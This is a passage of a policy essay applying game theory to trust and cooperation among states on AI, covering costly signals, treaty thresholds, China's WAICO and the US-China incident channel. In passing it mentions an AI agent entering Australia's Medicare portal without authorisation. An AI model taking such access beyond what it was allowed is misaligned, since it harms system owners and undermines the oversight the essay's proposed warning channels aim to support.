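The earliest of those steps had little to do with weapons, and the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors think there was a reason for that. In "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", they argue that domestic decisions often build trust between rivals better than arms cuts do, because such decisions reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

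A country that cuts its arsenal is in danger if its rival does not. But freeing a dissident or legalising private business has much the same value to a government whatever its rival does. McManus and her coauthors call this payoff independence. A government that wants such a reform can go ahead even if it is almost certain that its rival is hostile, and one that dislikes it can't blame its refusal on fear of being cheated.

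Domestic decisions are informative only if they are related to foreign policy. Suppose 80% of trustworthy governments and 20% of untrustworthy ones would make a certain reform. If B's trust in A starts at 0.1, seeing the reform raises it to 0.31, which is still far below 2/3. But if A's trust in B rises by as much, the range of suitable first steps in the earlier table widens from 0.105–0.118 to 0.36–0.57. Domestic reform might therefore make an arms agreement possible without being enough to replace it.

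The order of events in the 1980s fits this account, since Sakharov's release and the first economic reforms came before the INF Treaty. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, thought that the Soviet foreign minister's changing attitude to human rights had probably done most to convince Shultz that the two men had compatible goals. But arms negotiations took place in the same years, so nobody can fully separate the effects. Some officials also needed more evidence. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until late 1988, sceptics could still argue that the Soviet Union would return to its old ways.

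Reforms can build trust without being liberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, Washington withheld recognition, partly because the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, had past communist ties. His government suppressed communists and reformed the economy by undemocratic means, and President Kennedy received him at the White House before the end of the year. Washington wanted a reliable anti-communist ally, and the repression was evidence that Park would be one. This counts against the view that trust depends on shared democratic values, since the Americans were reassured by a sign that Park shared a particular goal.

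AI safety laws could send a similar signal. A government that makes its own developers test models and report accidents protects its citizens whatever other countries do, and shows its rivals that it takes the danger seriously. But if the rules slow its developers down, they could fall behind developers in rival countries that don't adopt similar rules. That risk would be fairly small for a law requiring incident reports and much larger for a national limit on training.

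### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply signalling theory to a more difficult promise. They suppose that the United States develops AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country does. Its rivals might fear that this would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it.

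Their question is how the United States could show that it would not use this power to threaten another country's survival. "Restraint" here means refraining from using an advantage, and the United States could go on developing AI. Their game has three steps:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal.
2. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
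3. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

In this game, a signal does not work if the sender loses the same amount whatever happens later. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing extra to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a war. A restrained United States would accept a loss of up to 20 to send a signal that prevented war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 120, because peace would also give it time to achieve dominance. The aggressive government would therefore send any such signal that the restrained one would.

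This differs from Kydd's model, in which an untrustworthy state that behaves well in the first round misses a chance to exploit its partner. Here the only chance comes later, so the aggressive state loses nothing by waiting. In the race with an initial trust of 0.4, the first step also had to be at least half as important as the final decision, and it is hard to think of anything a government could give up today that would be half as important as lasting dominance.

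A penalty that the United States would face only if it broke its word is more promising. In the example, a penalty of at least 100 would make even an aggressive government keep its word. The rival could then rely on the commitment without knowing which type of government it was facing.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to this. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and other states may no longer be able to impose it. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts those already there.

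They examine several measures that could be combined:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The models might refuse to help with an attack | Training is unreliable, and a developer could undo it |
| Giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | A president who broke the promise would face more opposition | Voters may not object to breaking a promise to an adversary |
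| Keeping many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them | The United States might take them back by force |
| Building weapons that can fire only after an attack | They could not be used for a first strike | Either side might deceive the trigger, and other weapons would remain |
| Disabling important American assets automatically after a first strike | The punishment would need no decision by a weaker state | A false alarm could be disastrous |

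They consider the last three speculative and far outside current policy. More ordinary options include diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes.

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be difficult to make if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage, though a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs might make it achievable. They think restraint is more feasible if rivals are uncertain, as they probably would be. They also think it deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding war, but do not claim it is the best option.

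A numerical example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival would lose 10 if the United States exploited its advantage and 3 from a preventive war. It will then attack if it puts the chance of exploitation above 30%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The product is 39%, so the rival attacks. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 60%, the product would be 29%, and the rival would not attack. The United States would have prevented a war even though its rival still thought it would probably exploit an advantage.

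But reassurance can backfire, because a promise about how the United States would use a new weapon suggests that the weapon may be coming. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk for several measures. In the example, if the first two figures each rose to 80% while the third fell to 60%, their product would be 38% and the rival would attack after all.

### When nobody can see the restraint

A government that holds back on AI usually has nothing to display, and a rival cannot easily tell its restraint from secret work.

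Suppose A announces a pause, and every untrustworthy state in A's position would also announce one and then continue in secret. If B detects secret work with probability q, a share 1 − q of these states will pass as honest. With an initial trust of 0.4, B can tolerate at most a third of them passing, so q must be at least 2/3. In the textbook example of an agreement between patient states, a 1/9 chance of getting caught was enough to deter cheating. Learning whether A is trustworthy therefore requires a detection probability six times as high as deterring cheating did in that example.

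A first mover can make this easier by choosing a visible step, such as letting foreign inspectors measure a data centre's electricity use. An inspection is harder to fake than an announcement, though it would not rule out hidden sites.

An incident report from A is also visible, at least to B, and B can judge how embarrassing it is. An untrustworthy state could send trivial reports to look cooperative, so B would learn more about A's trustworthiness from a report of an incident that A had good reason to hide.

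A might start with an incident that would be embarrassing but not dangerous if it leaked, and report more serious ones if B responded in kind. Sending the first report privately would limit the damage, but it could still leak. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), which builds on Kydd's work, finds that even a small chance of leaks can create a public reputation that traps both sides in lasting peace or conflict. A would therefore also have to consider what other governments might conclude from the report.

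A state's intentions can also change after a single generous act. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help by renewing a government's assurances, and regular reports should help in the same way. A state that reports every year gives its partners newer evidence than one that made a single generous act under a previous government.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and the publication Transformer.

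The old pledge required Anthropic to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new policy, it would hold back only when a pause was less likely to let a rival overtake it. The change is understandable if the race is a stag hunt, but it also shows how little a promise constrains a company that can rewrite it. A competitor that had relied on the original pledge could have done nothing in response except distrust Anthropic's next one.

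In September 2026 Anthropic made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. This is close to what Osgood proposed, since one side announced a limited step and the other promised to reciprocate. Evaluators inside a company might also see how it uses its unreleased models.

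Neither promise can be counted as kept so far. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and the plan for evaluators was less than four weeks old in early October. How much the evaluators could show would depend on what the companies let them see and whether they could publish it.

Both companies are also in an easier position than two rival governments. They are under American law, so Congress could turn their promises into legal duties, and a court could enforce a contract that gave evaluators access. The same evaluators could work at both companies without revealing either one's secrets to a foreign power. If one company cheated, the other might lose customers, but its country's independence would not be at risk. The United States and China would have to agree on evaluators both would admit, and no court could stop either government from expelling them.

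## How cooperation starts among many states

When two states want to cooperate, each knows that nothing will happen unless both take part. In a larger group, a state can hope that the others will do the work without it.

Suppose each state in a group of ten can choose to do thorough safety testing. A state that tests gives up something worth 3 and makes all ten states, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 to each. If n states test, each of them ends up with n − 3, and each state that doesn't test gets n. A state that tests alone therefore loses 2. If two states test, they lose 1 each. Three break even, and four gain 1 each.

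Governments can start such cooperation in three ways. A small club can begin work and invite others later. A universal body can require so little of its members that hardly any state refuses to join. Or states can sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. In the table, the universal body's duties are a tenth as burdensome (0.3) and bring a tenth of the benefit (0.1).

| Arrangement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
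|---|---|---|---|
| Club of four | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Universal body with weak duties | 0.7 | no outsiders | 7 |
| Pledge that binds at four | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Pledge that binds at seven | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| Pledge that binds at ten | 7 | no outsiders | 70 |

A state would save only 0.2 by staying out of the universal body, and many governments would give that up to avoid looking uncooperative. But ten states each doing a tenth of their share of the work produce only a quarter as much as four states each doing their full share.

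The club achieves more, but its founders have to trust each other, because the first state to start testing is worse off until others follow. The club also doesn't grow by itself, because a fifth state would get 2 by joining and 4 by staying out.

### A promise that binds only when enough others join

If a pledge takes effect only once four states have signed, no state has to fear acting alone. A state that signs loses nothing while it waits for three others, and gets a payoff of 1 once they have signed. If exactly three others have signed, the next state gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing.

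Signing is then safe, but each state would still rather not be one of the four that sign, because the other six will get 4 each without contributing. All ten may therefore wait for others to sign, much as the states in Fearon's model hold out for better terms.

A threshold of ten solves this problem, because no state can benefit from the pledge without joining it. But any one state can then block the pledge. Suppose all ten governments want it, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing to get it through its legislature. A pledge that needs all ten has a 35% chance of taking effect, compared with 99% for one that needs seven.

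The clause also counts signatures, which do not show whether states are keeping their promises. If one of four members secretly skips its testing, it gets 3 instead of 1, while the other three get 0. If two skip it, the honest members lose 1 each, which is the loss the pledge was supposed to prevent. If the others stop testing as soon as they catch a cheat, the cheat gets 0. They must then catch cheating at least two times in three to remove the gain from it.

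In a pledge of ten, the other members would have to catch a cheat only two times in nine, because a cheat would have more to lose. But their threat to stop is harder to believe, because if one member cheats, the other nine still get 6 each by carrying on and would get nothing by stopping.

A threshold is therefore more useful for a limit on large data centres, which members can partly check, than for a promise to report incidents.

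The protection may also end once the pledge has taken effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty stays in force even if its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, so states that want to keep the protection have to write it into the treaty.

### Thresholds in three treaties

| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
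| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | 11 members with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | In force on 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 55 members, including developed countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force in February 2005, without the United States |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states named in an annex | Not in force |

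The Montreal Protocol's threshold ensured that the treaty covered most of the market from the start, but other rules led more countries to join. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they agreed to pay for a fund that helped poorer members switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In the ten-state example, any penalty above 2 for outsiders would bring in the fifth state.

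Kyoto's threshold gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The United States had produced about 36% of the developed countries' emissions in 1990, so the others could reach 55% only with Russia, which had produced about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol then took effect without limiting American emissions, and Canada left in 2012 without a penalty.

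The negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty wanted to include every state with nuclear technology, so they named 44 states with power or research reactors and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. At the end of 2023, nine ratifications were missing: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. Yet the treaty's monitoring stations were already working, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. States can evidently build a system to verify a treaty before the treaty takes effect.

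All three rules would be awkward for frontier AI. A treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol and take effect only once its members held two-thirds of the world's AI infrastructure. Clemens Fuest estimates that the United States has 75%, so it would meet that condition alone, and no group could meet it without the United States. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify would give each a veto over the treaty taking effect, as in the test-ban treaty. A treaty that required only a minimum number of states could take effect without any leading developer.

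### When admission is a test

A group of states can use its entry rules to learn about applicants. Kydd's 2001 study of NATO enlargement treats the conditions for joining as costly signals. In 1995 NATO said that candidates should settle ethnic and border disputes peacefully and put their armed forces under civilian control. Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia and Romania that confirmed their borders, and NATO invited it to join in 1997. Giving up a territorial claim is easy for a government that wants good relations with its neighbours, but hard for one that hopes to move the border.

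The conditions for membership have to be demanding enough to deter ambitious governments. Suppose the burden of meeting them is 2 for a peaceful government and 7 for an ambitious one. If membership is worth 5, only the peaceful government will apply. If it is worth 8, both will, and the club can't tell them apart by whether they meet the conditions.

A test that reassures members can also alarm those left out. Russia could learn little about NATO's intentions from Hungary's treaties, while the alliance gained territory and troops. Suppose Russia thought there was a 70% chance that NATO was purely defensive, and believed that an aggressive alliance would certainly enlarge and a defensive one would do so 60% of the time. Seeing NATO enlarge would lower its estimate to 58%. In the invented race, where the trust threshold is 2/3, that drop would move Russia from holding back to racing.

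An AI club might require states that apply to make their developers report serious incidents and admit foreign evaluators. Members would learn something about each state from whether it accepted. But a club that excluded China could damage trust with China, as NATO's enlargement did with Russia. Outsiders would be less alarmed by conditions that any state could meet, because they could respond by applying.

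### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has founded a body that is open to everyone and requires little of its members. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement that establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Because the founders signed together, none of them had to go first.

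Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that in November a Chinese spokesman counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran.

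The list does not include the United States or any other G7 country, any member of the European Union, India, or South Korea. Anna Sytnik writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that Bangladesh chose to be an observer and that Singapore was considering an invitation.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the organisation's principles as the purposes of the UN Charter, a people-centred approach and "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". SESEC adds respect for national sovereignty and civilisational diversity. Members therefore need not have similar political systems, and they include both Brazil, a democracy, and Cuba. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres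 welcomed the organisation and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source software, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Members pay annual dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union and may leave with a year's notice.

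None of the WAICO functions Magliveras lists obliges a member to test a model, report an incident or limit a training run. Sytnik notes that members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration, and that the agreement creates no permanent body of independent scientists. WAICO has general rules for its members, as Ruggie's definition of multilateralism requires, but those rules barely cover the conduct that makes frontier AI dangerous.

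States have a clear reason to join anyway, because WAICO offers benefits that outsiders may not get. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran asked for affordable access to AI models and computing power at a WAICO meeting in Beijing in November. Such a benefit would bring the fifth state into the ten-state club if it were worth more than 2. But joining to get technology is little evidence that a country would keep a promise that required sacrifice, and the agreement sets no admission criteria that could provide more evidence.

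WAICO may still matter because, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues, it can shape how the world uses AI without having authority over anyone. If members buy Chinese systems built to common standards, those standards could eventually include safety tests. Since China is a member, the tests could affect some leading developers. But Beijing would have to want this, because it hosts the organisation and supplies much of what members hope to obtain.

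The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and members need not have any share of the world's AI industry. China ratified on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the report is weak evidence that a third state has ratified.

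Magliveras worries that with so few members WAICO would become little more than a bilateral arrangement. Each member has one vote, and the council decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, so China could in principle lose a vote. If all 38 founders ratify, the minimum quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group on supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO in the summer of 2026. Sytnik reports that the United States drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could be excluded from Pax Silica. If Washington enforced it, members would have to prove their loyalty by forgoing the Chinese system, but this wouldn't show how carefully they handle AI. In November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO,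 according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### The United Nations and a European convention

Nearly every state is already a member of the United Nations. In August 2025 its General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new bodies, neither of which deals with military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise existing research without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others, first held in July 2026.

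Magliveras says these initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI. But the panel could help at an earlier stage, because a common assessment might reduce the distrust that arises when governments disagree about how dangerous an AI race is. The panel will have trouble assessing what developers do not disclose.

The Council of Europe's binding 2024 convention on AI requires more, and fewer states have fully committed to it. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the convention does not explicitly cover private companies' own use of AI and leaves that to each state. This is a large gap for frontier AI because private companies build most of it.

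The convention needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to Longterm Wiki. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Georgia could easily sign both this convention and the WAICO agreement, and has done so, because neither requires much that the other forbids.

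### Starting without Washington and Beijing

Middle powers are countries with influence but few or no frontier developers, such as Canada, Japan, Britain and the larger members of the European Union. They could form a club or sign a pledge without waiting for the United States and China. What they could achieve depends on whose conduct creates the danger.

In the ten-state example, every state mattered equally. Suppose instead that restraint by each of two leading states is worth 4 to every state, and restraint by each of the other eight is worth only 0.25. If all eight show restraint, each gives up 3 and gets back 2, so no threshold among the eight would make the pledge worthwhile. A pause in frontier training among middle powers alone would have this problem.

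Sharing warnings is more promising, because the victims of an incident can report it too. Australia did not build the agent that entered its Medicare portal, but once it knew what had happened, it could describe the intrusion to other governments. If several countries that use the same American models promised to share such reports, each would receive more warnings than it could collect alone. They would still not learn about failures that stayed inside a company or intrusions that nobody noticed.

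Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a University of Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from four international organisations, also favours starting with one such task. It recommends cooperating in specific domains, where practical results can lead to more cooperation, rather than seeking comprehensive agreement on broad principles first. As with Osgood's small first moves, success at an easy task is weak evidence of how a partner will behave when more is at stake.

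Middle powers can also set conditions for companies that sell to them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office if they offer those models in the EU. This requirement covers American and Chinese companies without any promise from their governments. But a company can keep a dangerous model in-house or sell it elsewhere. The US government can also withdraw access, as it did in June 2026.

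Some middle powers have more influence over chips, because Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make equipment and memory that frontier developers need. Their governments could allow sales only to countries that admitted inspectors to large data centres. If one government did this alone, its companies might lose customers for nothing, but a pledge that took effect only when all the main suppliers had joined would reduce that risk. The pledge would not protect them from American retaliation, and all three countries rely on the United States for much of their defence.

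## What the United States and China have agreed without shared values

The governments of the United States and China have reached several understandings about AI since 2024, which suggests that cooperation on AI doesn't depend on shared values. One country is a democracy and the other a one-party state, and both want to lead in AI. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes President Trump as saying after his latest meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

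### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and seem to have had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, like earlier talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A Chinese press release that August indicated that a second round would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024).

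The second round did not take place under President Biden. He and Xi did affirm, when they met in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither government had an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision, so each could promise to keep humans in control without relying much on the other.

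The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz reported that in July the two sides still had no date, place or list of participants, and that China wanted technical talks instead of political ones.

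On 20 September, days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, and had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

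Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An incident channel without rules

The public promise to create the incident channel is one sentence long. In the White House's version, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version is almost the same but has "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

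By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel was not yet operating, and sources told Reuters that the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). There is no public evidence that either has warned the other of an incident.

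Experts interviewed by VOA proposed different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

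If an American AI agent had entered a Chinese portal the way OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because the damage was so small. Until the governments choose a threshold, either could keep quiet about such a case without breaking a promise.

Liu Chong, of a Chinese state-affiliated institute, has argued for a shared vocabulary of AI risk. This would help because two governments cannot tell whether a promise was kept if they disagree about what it covers. Experts from both countries have started work on one unofficially. In the thirteenth round of a dialogue involving Tsinghua University, they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International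 Security Successfully Held*.

Triolo thinks each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says that China's frameworks call for rapid reporting. California and New York have reporting laws, but at the federal level, an executive order from June set up only a voluntary framework, under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release.

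A warning is supposed to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that the two countries could still make this mistake because they have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Also, if Chinese engineers found an American AI agent in a power company's network, Washington would say it was an accident whether or not this was true. Beijing would get the message quickly through the channel but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

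### Two accounts of the same agreements

The governments describe their agreements differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Planned work | incident warnings, testing models before release, keeping humans in command | risks and benefits in general |
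| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | humans always involved | AI in general must always remain under human control |

The difference in names is minor, but it shows that the two sides can describe the same agreement differently. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use it.

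Trump's descriptions of what China wants have also varied. Before the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. During Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. After Shenzhen, he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At most one of these can be a full account of China's position, so one leader's description of a private conversation is weak evidence of what the other has accepted.

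This is a particular problem for the understanding on military decisions, which the public knows about only from American officials. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in the state-run Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

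Bessent also gave two different versions of the understanding in that interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. If an officer ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but not the second, because a human launched the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

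Both militaries have reasons to prefer the looser version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A commander who has to wait for a human decision may lose time to an enemy who doesn't, so this promise would be hardest to keep in a war between the two countries.

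### Reciprocity and the chip rules

American and Chinese leaders both talk about reciprocity, but seldom in connection with AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit describes "fairness and reciprocity" as the basis for the whole relationship. Bessent called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" in a speech on 10 November that also covered trade and AI, according to bdnews24 (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi used the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" when discussing cooperation against drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud.

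Specific reciprocity is easier in trade than in AI safety because the two sides can measure what they exchange. Under the proposed trade deal between the United States and China, for example, each country would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad without buying the chips. China's foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The day before the rules came out, the United States and nine partners had called for action against "economic coercion" in a declaration on AI supply chains.

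Washington has tried to keep competition with China separate from cooperation on AI safety. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September talks excluded chip export controls, which Beijing has long wanted to reopen. Bessent said that racing China and keeping humans in military decisions were "two very different" matters. The first evidence supports him, since Xi went ahead with the summit and still promised to cooperate on AI safety.

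Beijing has sometimes let a dispute over one subject stop talks on another. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with Washington because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. But Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima on nuclear weapons four months later, so a suspension does not have to end all cooperation on a related subject.

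Even if the talks continue, the chip dispute could make promises about AI harder to keep, partly because neither side can be sure how long the cooperation will last. If the patient states in the earlier textbook example saw a 20% chance each year that a trade dispute would end their cooperation on AI, each would have to catch 39% of the other's breaches instead of 11%.

The dispute may also make an honest report more damaging to the country that files it. In the incident-report example, each side gains 3 if both report. Suppose a Chinese report on a dangerous model revealed that a company had trained it on smuggled American chips, and Washington responded with restrictions that lowered China's payoff by 4. China would end up with −1 even if the United States always reciprocated, so no amount of trust in American warnings would make the exchange worthwhile.

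This fear would be reasonable, because CNN has reported that some of Nvidia's most advanced chips have reached China despite the export controls. The two governments could promise not to use incident reports to enforce trade restrictions, but China would have trouble checking whether a new restriction was based on one of its reports or on American intelligence.

Linking trade and AI could also help. If hiding a serious incident put a tariff deal at risk, each government would have more reason to report it. But this works only when the other side discovers the breach, so it would do more to enforce the promise to hold talks than the promise to send warnings.

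Beijing also has better ways to retaliate than withholding warnings. If China hid an incident to punish Washington for the chip rules, Washington would probably not notice and would feel no pressure to change them. Restrictions on minerals are much more visible. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the broader trade truce runs out on 10 January. If Beijing wanted to retaliate through AI, it would probably publicly cancel a round of talks.

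### A first step, or only talk

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

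The GCSP article is more hopeful. It points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical measures and then grew. Xiao likewise thinks practical cooperation on AI safety can exist alongside competition. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sets a lower target for the near term, which is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

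Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expects less. He told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year but that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively. American officials have also avoided obligations. Bessent presented the incident channel as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

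For now, the sceptics describe the agreements more accurately, because the public texts commit neither government to anything specific beyond talking and setting up a channel. The hopeful view is a prediction about what will follow. The Geneva talks are a poor precedent for it, since the second round that China announced never took place. The best evidence for it is the Lima statement, which came six months after Geneva and settled a substantive, if easy, point.

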